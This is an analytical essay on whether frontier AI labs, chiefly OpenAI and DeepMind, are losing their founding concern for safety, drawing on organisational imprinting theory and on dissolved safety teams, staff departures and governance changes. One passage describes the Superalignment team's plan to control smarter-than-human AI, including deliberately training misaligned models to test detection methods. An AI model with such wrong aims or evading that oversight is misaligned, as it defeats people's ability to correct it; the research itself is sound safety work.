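# Dissolved safety teams and departing safety staff at AI labs as evidence that founding priorities fade

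## The argument and the idea of an organisational imprint

In May 2024 OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which it had created less than a year earlier to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company that week, and OpenAI said its research groups would absorb the work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

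Some observers take this and similar events as evidence that OpenAI and some of its rivals are losing the concern about safety they were founded with. They argue that these companies began unusually worried about the dangers of what they were building, but as they grew and started to earn money, they closed the teams that worked on those dangers, and the people who worried most about them left. On this view, the number of closed teams and departed staff gives some idea of how fast the founding concern is fading.

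Organisation theorists use the word "imprint" for a lasting trait that an organisation picks up in its formative period. In their terms, the claim is that frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, had a safety imprint that is decaying. The evidence is mostly about what has happened to safety staff, the employees whose main job is to study or reduce harm from those models.

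### From departures to priorities

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, made the inference by elimination within days of the Superalignment closure. He argued that OpenAI was close to the best employer in the world for an engineer who believed AI could cause a catastrophe, because it had the strongest models to study, plenty of money, and a position from which to raise the alarm. He reasoned that such an engineer would give up a great deal by leaving, and would do so only if the company had stopped supporting safety work.

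Salib considered and rejected two other explanations. The first was that the team had become unnecessary and its heads were trying to stay relevant. He rejected this because Sutskever and Leike could both have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable, and Leike had helped invent the training method that made chatbots useful. The second was that people inside OpenAI had come to disagree in good faith about the danger. Salib thought ten months was too short a time to dismiss a threat that the company itself had treated as existential. He was left with two possibilities, that OpenAI had turned against taking safety seriously or that it had been "just kidding all along".

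The argument is weakest on how much Leike gave up by leaving. He went to Anthropic, a rival lab whose founders had themselves left OpenAI over differences about safety, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts. A move between two employers that both pay for alignment research is weaker evidence of abandonment than Salib supposed, though it does show which employer Leike preferred. If the "kidding" reading is right and OpenAI never had the concern, the story of decay fails altogether.

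Later writers have applied the same reasoning to a series of exits. *Pathways to AGI* treats OpenAI's losses from 2020 to 2024 as connected events. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation and described the case against OpenAI as one of systematic retreat from a safety-first mission while the company scaled up. After news in July 2026 that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) placed his exit in a long line of departures and disbanded teams. The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), so even whether a team has closed can be disputed.

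### What counts as an imprint

The word "imprinting" comes from the study of animals. In 1873 the British amateur biologist Douglas Spalding reported that domestic birds tend to follow the first moving object they see, and in the 1930s the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz called this imprinting. He held that it differed from other learning because the animal acquires the habit only during a short period early in life and keeps it even after being separated from the first object and exposed to others. *Imprinting in Family Firms*, a chapter on imprinting in business research, traces how the idea spread from biology to the study of organisations.

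That path begins with the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who examined how the society around an organisation affects life inside it in his chapter *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965). He used "social structure" to mean any stable feature of the surroundings, including laws, institutions and the make-up of the population. He observed that an industry's present structure was related to its age. The way industries employed people still reflected the social and economic conditions of the period in which they arose. *Social Structure & Organizations*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the chapter, points out that such forms often lasted despite efforts to change them. Stinchcombe was interested in the environment, but the argument about AI labs draws mostly on later research into founders and their beliefs.

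Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik supplied a more exact definition in their 2013 review, *Imprinting: Toward a Multilevel Theory*. It has three parts:

- An organisation passes through a brief sensitive period, in which its surroundings affect it unusually strongly.
- During that period it develops characteristics that reflect prominent features of those surroundings.
- The characteristics persist even though the surroundings later change a good deal.

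One can observe persistence only after conditions have changed, so a lab's caution in years when nobody was paying for speed is little evidence of it. For OpenAI, the great change came with ChatGPT in November 2022 and Microsoft's $10 billion investment within a few months. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, begins its account with these events. If persistence is part of the definition of an imprint, then a concern for safety that gave way as soon as serious money arrived was never an imprint. An imprint can be said to decay only if it first outlasts the conditions that produced it and then fades.

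Imprinting differs from path dependence, in which a technology or practice stays in use because it has built up advantages over time, even where a more efficient alternative exists. Path dependence usually starts with an accident, and the pattern becomes more dominant over a long chain of later events. An imprint reflects the conditions of a short period and then stays roughly the same. If a lab kept testing its models for dangerous abilities because customers, regulators and its own engineers had all come to rely on the results, that would be path dependence, and one would expect the practice to become harder to drop each year. An imprint need not gain support in this way, so it could decay.

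A cohort effect is a similarity among organisations that began at the same time and share a set of experiences. Marquis and Tilcsik treat it as an outcome that several processes can produce, unlike imprinting, which is a process that can have several outcomes. If labs founded within a few years of each other all talk about catastrophic risk, the similarity alone does not show that imprinting caused it, because they may have hired from the same small circle of researchers.

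### What happens to an imprint later

*What's Past Is Prologue* (Simsek, Fox and Heavey, 2015) reviews 119 studies from the scattered field of imprinting research and separates the formation of an imprint (genesis) from its later transformation (metamorphosis) and its effects on what the organisation does (manifestation). The decay argument concerns metamorphosis. Once formed, an imprint may persist, amplify (become more pronounced), or decay partly or completely. Amplification might occur, for example, if a lab known for caution attracted cautious applicants and so grew more cautious. Decay can make room for reimprinting, in which the organisation acquires new lasting features, or a modified version of the old ones, during a later transition.

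*Imprinting in Family Firms* illustrates reimprinting with an Irish tea company whose chief executive in 1979 was a public figure, like his father and grandfather. After he helped pass a controversial bill, people falsely claimed that the tea contained poison, and the family received death threats. The crisis led the family to abandon the public role it had held for three generations, and later generations also stayed out of public life.

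An old imprint can also survive underneath a new one. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, followed a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. Members passed on the founders' imprint from below while new leaders reshaped it from above. The researchers call the result a sedimented imprint: the original trait persisted, but its function and outward form changed. Founders of an AI lab can likewise leave without taking the imprint with them. A lab can also go on sincerely using the word "safety" for work that its founders would not have had in mind, and counting teams or people would not reveal that change.

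Sensitive periods can also occur after an organisation's first years. Marquis and Tilcsik describe them as periods of transition, when an organisation is easier to shape than usual. Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting*, found one at the German optics firm Zeiss. The physicist Ernst Abbe joined twenty years after the firm's founding in 1846, put the design of microscopes on a scientific basis, and left lasting marks on the firm alongside the founder's.

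A merger or a stock market listing is a transition of this kind because it reopens many settled questions at once, including who owns the company, whom its directors answer to, how it pays its staff, and which of two sets of procedures survives. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe how a publicly traded company can move away from its social aims, a process they call amoral drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains their reasoning with the case of a bidder who offers to buy the company and raise its profits by making it "dirty", for instance by dropping a costly precaution. A small shareholder may dislike the plan, but has too few votes to affect the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who want to keep control foresee this and adopt the dirty strategy themselves. Many directors also believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, so the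 drift can occur even without a bidder.

A restructuring without a public listing may also open a sensitive period. OpenAI's recent restructuring left its nonprofit foundation with a 26 percent stake in the business and Microsoft with 27 percent (Fortune, 2026).

### Four routes by which a safety imprint could fade

Departures get the most attention of the ways founding priorities can fade, and their effect depends on who leaves. Suppose a lab has 100 people, 20 of whom put safety first. If ten people leave at random, on average two will be from the safety-minded group and its share will stay at 20 percent. If all ten come from that group, its share will fall to 11 percent. This second pattern, in which departures are concentrated among people with a particular view, is called selective attrition.

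Attrition can also preserve a culture. *Set in Stone*, a 2026 conference paper on corporate culture, found that strong cultures tend to stay strong over the following decade, and that the selection and attrition of employees help to explain why a founding imprint lasts. If the people who leave are those who do not fit, then a run of departures among safety staff suggests either that they no longer fit or that the company never selected people to fit a safety culture. The departures show that a founding priority has faded only if the second explanation can be ruled out.

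A founding imprint can be diluted even if no one leaves. If the same lab grows from 100 people to 1,000 and its safety-minded group grows from 20 to 80, the group's share of the company falls from 20 percent to 8 even though its size has quadrupled. Whether the imprint has faded depends on whether priorities follow the number of people who hold them or their share of the company, and imprinting theory does not settle that.

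Replacing a company's leaders can change its direction even if few other staff leave. *Organizational Development as Generative Entrenchment*, which applies a theory from developmental biology to organisations, suggests that norms and policies at the top are "stickier" than those lower down. Changes there should therefore be rarer than ordinary staff turnover, and are probably better evidence that priorities have changed. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Most of the directors who had voted him out then lost their seats. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes this as a shift from safety-focused directors to mostly senior figures from government and the technology industry.

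The last route is a change of rules, written or unwritten. Fortune reported that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times across nine annual tax filings and removed the last reference to safety in the 2025 form. Unwritten rules are harder to observe. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the company's norms seemed to be shifting and that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI said it fired them for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Rules can also protect an imprint. *Imprinting in Family Firms* cites work by Pieper and colleagues on businesses in which simple rules, such as employing relatives only on merit, helped the founders' imprint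 last across generations.

### The argument in numbered steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The frontier labs began with a safety imprint.
2. The closing of safety teams and the departure of safety staff show that the labs are losing it.
3. These losses exceed baseline turnover, the rate at which comparable staff leave, or comparable teams close, for ordinary reasons.
4. Commercialisation and growth cause the losses.
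5. Therefore the imprint decays, at a rate that one can estimate.

No single author puts forward all five steps of the argument, which combines organisation theory with public commentary. Salib comes closest, arguing that OpenAI professed concern for safety from its founding, that the departures show it has lost that concern, and that profit is the likely cause. He does not use imprinting theory, compare the departures with ordinary turnover, or propose a rate at which founding priorities fade.

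Step 1 is a historical claim, and it could be false. The founders may have cared less about safety than they said, or they may have cared but built nothing that lasted.

Step 2 treats a team as the sign of a founding trait. Superalignment is an imperfect sign because OpenAI created the team eight years after the company's founding in 2015. Dissolving the team ended it as a unit with its own leader and remit, but the same people could still do the same work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI described the change this way in 2024, and Axios notes that Google and Meta defended the scattering of their own safety and responsibility teams in similar terms. Critics reply that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in company decisions. That is a good reason to worry about a closure, but finding out how much work stopped requires tracking the people, the budget and the tasks.

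Commentators have mostly overlooked step 3. Researchers change jobs and companies reorganise for many reasons, so even a long list of exits is weak evidence unless we know how many people could have left and how many would have left anyway.

Step 4 has the most theory behind it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* starts from Hart and Zingales and predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably both drift towards profit, even though they had shielded their boards from shareholders. The pressure comes from "superstakeholders", such as employees and large technology partners who hold big claims on a lab's future profits. When the OpenAI board dismissed Altman, employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, and the board gave way. If this is right, it contradicts the usual assumption that staff protect the founding concern. Most of them have a financial reason to favour profit,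 and every new employee with equity adds to the pressure, which makes it hard to separate growth from commercialisation as a cause of the drift.

Safety staff might also leave because they quarrelled with a particular manager, changed their minds about the danger, or received a better offer. Their departures may also carry a safety culture to other labs. Ahn and Greve (2025), in *Cultural Spawning*, study how founders bring elements of a former employer's culture into a new firm. The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic may have brought a safety imprint with them in this way, in which case the field lost less than OpenAI did.

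The idea in step 5, that an imprint fades at some speed, has a precedent in work on formerly socialist firms. *Socialist Imprint Decay*, by Banalieva and Roth, proposes that the imprint fades faster when the country carries out market reforms quickly and more slowly when the firm lived longer under socialism. It sorts firms into four types, from "Market Sprinters" to "Socialist Anchors". The typology doesn't give a rate for AI labs, but it does suggest measuring the decay from when the surroundings change rather than from the founding. If labs follow the same pattern, one that had existed for many years before the commercial rush of 2023 should keep its imprint longer than a younger one. OpenAI had about seven such years and Anthropic fewer than two, so OpenAI's imprint should last longer, which is the reverse of what most people who follow the two companies would guess. Either the analogy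 with socialist firms is poor or the strength of the original imprint matters more than its age.

A rate also makes sense only if the loss is gradual. If the remaining people and teams have a constant chance of leaving or closing each year (a steady hazard rate), one can calculate a half-life, the time it takes for half of them to go. If a lab instead loses its founding concern in a single event, such as a boardroom fight or a stock market listing, there is no half-life to calculate, and averaging the loss over the years before and after would be misleading.

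How fast an imprint fades matters to anyone who joins, funds or advises a young institution hoping to shape what it does later, because their effort has an effect only while the imprint lasts. Early influence would be very valuable if the half-life were thirty years, but with a half-life of two years, very little would remain by the time a lab's decisions carry the highest stakes.

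## Whether OpenAI and DeepMind began with a safety imprint

A lab's concern for safety can fade only if the lab had it to begin with. One can look for that early concern in the documents the founders wrote, the legal structure they chose and the people they hired. Departures give direct evidence only about the people, because a company can keep or abandon its charter regardless of who leaves.

### What OpenAI's founders put in writing

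OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a financial return (OpenAI, 2015). The founders encouraged their researchers to publish, offered to share any patents with the world, and named donors who had together committed $1 billion. They hoped that when human-level AI came within reach, there would be a leading institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

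Little of OpenAI's launch announcement concerns safety. The founders acknowledged that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", and used the word "safely" once, in a sentence about distributing AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that wording on launch day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

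In private they had discussed stronger measures, none of which appeared in the announcement. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk, the entrepreneur who became a major early donor, that "safety should be a first-class requirement", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Field reports in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that in October he proposed a Safety Board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and he wanted researchers' employment contracts to refer to the rule.

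OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, was much firmer. In it, OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity and committed itself to the research needed to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

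Few companies promise to help a competitor win, but nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the clause. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI. The Charter also gave OpenAI a reason to keep competing, because it said OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI could therefore compete for years without breaking the clause, as long as it judged that no rival met the conditions.

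The promise remained in place after OpenAI began raising large sums. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published a few months after ChatGPT, still listed it among the safeguards built into the company, though the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer included it (Euronews, 2026). Marquis and Tilcsik's definition requires a trait to persist after conditions change, and the promise did persist in writing. But OpenAI never declared that a rival had triggered the clause, so keeping it for eight years had required no sacrifice from the company.

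### From nonprofit to capped profit

The nonprofit form was a more substantial commitment than the announcement. OpenAI had no shareholders, and Field reports that its articles of incorporation said it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". Altman's June 2015 plan was to give researchers equity in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, so that their financial upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build". He expected this to reduce the conflict of interest.

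By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than they had planned. Talks about a for-profit company collapsed that September over how much control Musk would have. In March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a hybrid it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million stake could return $1 billion before the nonprofit received any of the excess.

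OpenAI's nonprofit board kept control of the company. Investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

These rules formally protected the mission, but the new structure let employees hold a financial stake in the technology they were building, which Altman's 2015 plan had tried to avoid.

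OpenAI also seems to have known that the structure might not last. In a draft that Altman sent Musk days before the announcement, the company said it had considered becoming a for-profit but was "afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission". In the published version, OpenAI replaced that sentence with one reserving the right to "update our implementation as the world changes". The company removed the cap on returns in its 2025 restructuring.

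### OpenAI's first safety staff

OpenAI did not start with a safety team, but it soon built one. Its launch announcement introduced the founding members as research engineers and scientists, and described none of them as a safety specialist. In its tax return for 2016, when it had 52 employees, OpenAI listed building a safety team among its accomplishments, according to a later copy of Field's exhibit list on the site Techyes.

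Dario Amodei joined from Google in 2016 and came to lead much of this work. Paul Christiano joined in 2017. That year they and several colleagues, including Leike and Shane Legg at DeepMind, published a way to train an AI system by having people repeatedly choose the better of two examples of its behaviour. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT using a method developed from this one.

Safety staff also had some say in how the company raised money. In January 2018, when OpenAI was considering an initial coin offering (a public sale of cryptocurrency tokens), Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it and that he would ask the whole staff for their views. OpenAI dropped the idea within weeks. Musk had also refused to support it because he thought it would destroy the company's credibility, so the safety team's concerns may not have been decisive.

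By March 2019 OpenAI LP had about 100 people, and safety was one of its three main areas of work, alongside capabilities and policy. This is good evidence of a safety imprint in OpenAI's staffing, because safety staff arrived within a year of the founding and safety remained a recognised area of work as the company grew. However, OpenAI did not break the 100 down by area, so any estimate of a later decline in safety's share of staff lacks a firm baseline.

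### DeepMind's attempts to bind its owner

DeepMind's founders voiced their concern earlier. Legg started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and in a 2011 interview he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. But DeepMind was an ordinary company with investors, and its legal form did not reflect this concern.

When Google bought the company in January 2014, the founders tried to change that by making the sale conditional on an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google agreed but never published the names of the board's members, and little is publicly known about what the board did. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, arguing that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google ended those talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported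 that May.

Any subsidiary might want more freedom from its parent, so DeepMind's bid for independence does not prove a concern for safety. The ethics board is better evidence, because the founders asked for it when a buyer could still have abandoned the deal. Neither attempt seems to have given DeepMind a lasting check on its owner.

Hassabis also challenged OpenAI's approach to safety within weeks of its launch, writing to Musk in January 2016 that open-sourcing AI was no panacea for the safety problem and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". The *Email Archives* do not show the sender's name, but the copy published by Internal Tech Emails includes his first name. He had a competitive reason to object, since OpenAI was hiring from the same small pool of researchers as DeepMind. Sutskever nonetheless agreed with part of the criticism, and told Musk and Altman that OpenAI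 should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

DeepMind shows the risk of reading too much into departures. Both attempts to turn the founders' concern into a rule that Google had to follow failed, yet Hassabis still runs the company. Anyone who judged DeepMind by whether its founding chief executive had stayed would miss those failures and conclude that its imprint was intact.

### Safety as a recruiting pitch

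A sceptic could accept these facts and still argue that the early talk of safety was a way to attract researchers and donors. Some of the founders' emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI support this reading.

Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, wanted a message that would appeal to researchers, or at least those the lab hoped to hire. On launch day, DeepMind was reportedly preparing large counter-offers, and Altman wrote that his new staff were joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk's draft of the announcement warned that the pay would be low, but the published version left this out. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000.

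These emails are better evidence that the founders used openness and the nonprofit form to recruit. Neither Musk's nor Altman's draft of the opening paragraphs mentioned safety, and the word "safely" was added in the last three days. Sutskever's reply to Hassabis's criticism was also about openness. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI published that email in 2024, it ended the quotation just before those words.

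Safety may have done more to win over donors. Altman proposed the Safety Board in the same email in which he asked Musk for money. Musk was already well known for fearing AI, so Altman had reason to stress safety to him even in private. In 2017 Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested that he might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, according to notes by Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis.

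A quarrel that cost OpenAI money is better evidence that the founders meant some of what they said. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the for-profit structure he wanted could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk, who had already held back his quarterly $5 million donation, replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Sutskever and Brockman also had shares at stake, and admitted that the prospect of a financial return had kept them from raising the issue sooner. They feared an "AGI dictatorship", a concern that overlaps with those of safety researchers but differs from the fear of losing control of a machine.

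At the trial in spring 2026, both sides had obvious reasons to present the founding favorably. Musk testified that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had said it would be fine if AI wiped out humanity so long as the AI survived, according to Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors that Musk had really cared about beating Google, and that there was no record of a promise to remain a nonprofit forever. Altman testified that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only with a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

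The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, DW reported. The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, according to the Daily Journal.

The emails do support Savitt's point about Google, as rivalry with DeepMind is a constant theme in them. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". A determination to keep up with Google could also be a founding imprint, and OpenAI shows little sign of having lost it.

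### Why the founders' sincerity matters less than it seems

Even if the founders talked about safety mainly to attract people and money, they could still have left a safety imprint. A lab that advertises its concern for safety will attract applicants who share it. Once hired, they will expect the lab to act on that concern, complain when it does not, and help write its rules.

An email from Brockman to Musk in January 2018 gives an idea of how a calculation about reputation can become a rule. Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and wrote that, to keep it, OpenAI had to put more effort into safety and make clear that it would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". Two months later, Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter that included the promise to assist a rival. Whatever Brockman's motives, employees could now hold the company to that promise.

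This weakens one objection to the decay argument, Salib's suggestion that OpenAI was "just kidding." That may be true of the founders but not of the people they hired. If those people later left because the company no longer acted as they had expected, OpenAI lost a real commitment to safety among its staff.

Insincerity could still affect how long the imprint lasted. Leaders who adopt a principle because it helps them hire have less reason to keep it once they can hire without it. Brockman wrote in the same email that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay. A year later, the capped-profit company allowed OpenAI to offer equity and so compete for people who did not care much about the mission.

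If the imprint was in the people, it matters when they arrived. OpenAI set up Superalignment only in July 2023, after the commercial rush had begun and Amodei and others had left to found Anthropic. The team may have grown out of the founding concern, but it may equally have been an attempt to revive a weakened one, or a response to how fast the technology was moving. Its closure is therefore only indirect evidence about the founding imprint. Sutskever's resignation that week is more direct evidence because he had been at OpenAI from the start, whereas Leike had joined only in 2021.

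## The safety teams OpenAI created and dissolved

In early 2023 OpenAI had an alignment team under Jan Leike, which studied how to make AI systems do what people intend, and a trust and safety division under Dave Willner. Willner stepped down in July. By the end of the year OpenAI had given up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three new teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), which relays a report in The Information. Superalignment worked on controlling future systems smarter than people, Preparedness assessed models for dangerous abilities, and Safety Systems handled the safe release of advanced models. Two other teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, worked on policy and on the company's stated mission.

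OpenAI has since closed three of these five teams, and possibly a fourth. News reports usually say that it "disbanded" them, but the word covers very different events. A company may stop the work altogether, which is good evidence that it cares less about that work. It may spread the work among other teams, where it may continue without its own leader. Or it may rename the team, which is hardly any evidence, because the same people may still be doing the same work together.

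### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, led by Sutskever and Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Existing methods relied on human supervision, but people could not reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. The team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then scale up its work with a great deal of computing power.

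Most of the plan was about making that automated researcher trustworthy. Other AI systems would help people evaluate answers that were too hard to judge alone. Automated tools would search the model's behaviour and internal workings for signs of problems. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models (models with the wrong aims) to check that its methods could detect them.

The Superalignment team was partly an existing team under a new name. Leike said that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined it, as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported. Superalignment existed for ten months under that name, but if one counts both teams as one group, it may have lasted as long as three years, since Leike joined OpenAI in 2021.

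After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that Sutskever had not helped direct it since the board fight of November 2023. So Leike was the team's only active leader for its last six months, and OpenAI did not replace him when he resigned.

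Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work". The approach they described put much more emphasis on testing models already in development and less on theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe, so the work itself changed as well as who supervised it. OpenAI spread the team's members across the company, but it probably ended the four-year programme in the form it had announced.

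OpenAI continued to research alignment. By February 2026 it was advertising jobs on a team called Alignment, and by that summer it had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese. It is unclear how many of the original 25 were still doing this work, or whether the newer team had taken over the problem of controlling systems much smarter than people. It is therefore also unclear how much of Superalignment's work OpenAI ended and how much it spread across other teams.

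### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage, who had been at OpenAI for more than six years, led a team that worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI. On 23 October 2024 he announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. Its economists moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest of the staff moved to other teams. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) does not give the team's headcount or start date, so its lifespan is unknown.

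OpenAI was clearly spreading a function across other staff, and it had begun well before the closure. Brundage's job had once included safety testing methods and research into how governments and companies should handle current AI. Meyer writes that OpenAI gradually hired more senior people with backgrounds in politics and government, among them Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, who took over some of his near-term policy research. Brundage was left with only superhuman AGI. People in Silicon Valley call this "getting layered", and it often happens to early employees of fast-growing technology companies.

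This history is consistent with ordinary growth, in which a company replaces a generalist with several specialists. But the people who took over the work were also closer to OpenAI's lobbying and public relations. Lehane was vice president of global affairs and had worked in communications and policy at Airbnb. A researcher who reports to such an executive may study the same questions as before but feel less free to publish an unwelcome answer.

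OpenAI closed the team before its work was complete. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think the company's leadership would dispute this. In the statement that Meyer quotes, OpenAI praised his plan to do independent research and gave no reason for ending the team. It had also offered to support his work outside the company with funding, computing credits and early access to its models. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because he worried that the help would compromise his independence.

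### Mission Alignment

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said she was leaving. Joshua Achiam, a long-serving safety researcher, led it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported, in February 2026, that OpenAI had closed the team in the preceding weeks and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist", a new post studying how the world will change in response to AI. He left the company in July 2026.

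The team existed to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The word "alignment" in its name therefore differs from the usual meaning in AI research, which is making a model do what people intend. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission and the impact of AI, so much of its job was communication.

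Some coverage confused Achiam's mission alignment team with OpenAI's Alignment team, which develops methods to make AI follow human intent even in adversarial or high-stakes situations. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, wrote that the disbanded team had worked to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", and also quoted a job posting for the Alignment team. A summary of this TechCrunch article attributed the Alignment team's research to Achiam's team and reported that OpenAI had disbanded "an internal alignment team". Anyone who counted closures from such summaries would have recorded the loss of a technical research team that was still hiring.

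OpenAI told TechCrunch that the change was a routine reorganisation and that the team's members would do similar work elsewhere. The team had only seven people and its job was largely communication, so closing it can have had little direct effect on how safe OpenAI's models are. The closure may be better evidence about the founding imprint than about safety work, because OpenAI had given the team the job of explaining why the company existed and decided sixteen months later that it no longer needed such a team. The company was adding staff quickly, and new staff most need the mission explained, which counts against the possibility that the team was redundant because employees had already absorbed the mission.

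### The July 2026 merger of safety and research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Glaese, its vice president of research, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff about the change in a memo. Maxwell Zeff, who obtained the memo for Wired, reported that Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, was taking over from the departing Heidecke as interim head of Safety Systems and would report to Glaese.

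The reason, Chen wrote, was that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety staff needed to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

The merger made the safety organisation less independent, because the head of safety now reported to someone who was also responsible for research progress, but it did not close any team. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. If that is right, either the earlier arrangement had lapsed or OpenAI thought it had not gone far enough.

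That summer, as OpenAI prepared to list its shares, its second-in-command, chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer all stepped down or left within about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). A source told Axios that people saw the exits as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Because OpenAI was reorganising several areas at once, the merger alone is weak evidence that it had singled out safety. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation in August.

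### Preparedness

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and to design ways of containing those risks. OpenAI set out its rules for these assessments in a document called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new laws in California and the European Union, refers to the Preparedness Framework as an existing document. OpenAI could dissolve the team or weaken the rules without doing the other.

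Preparedness changed leaders often. Aleksander Mądry set up the team and led it until OpenAI moved him to another research role in 2024, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. By April 2025 a later head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also stepped down and become an intern on a healthcare team at the company. OpenAI then told the newsletter Obsolete that it had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", an internal committee under Sandhini Agarwal. So the team had lost some of its authority to this committee more than a year before anyone reported the team's closure.

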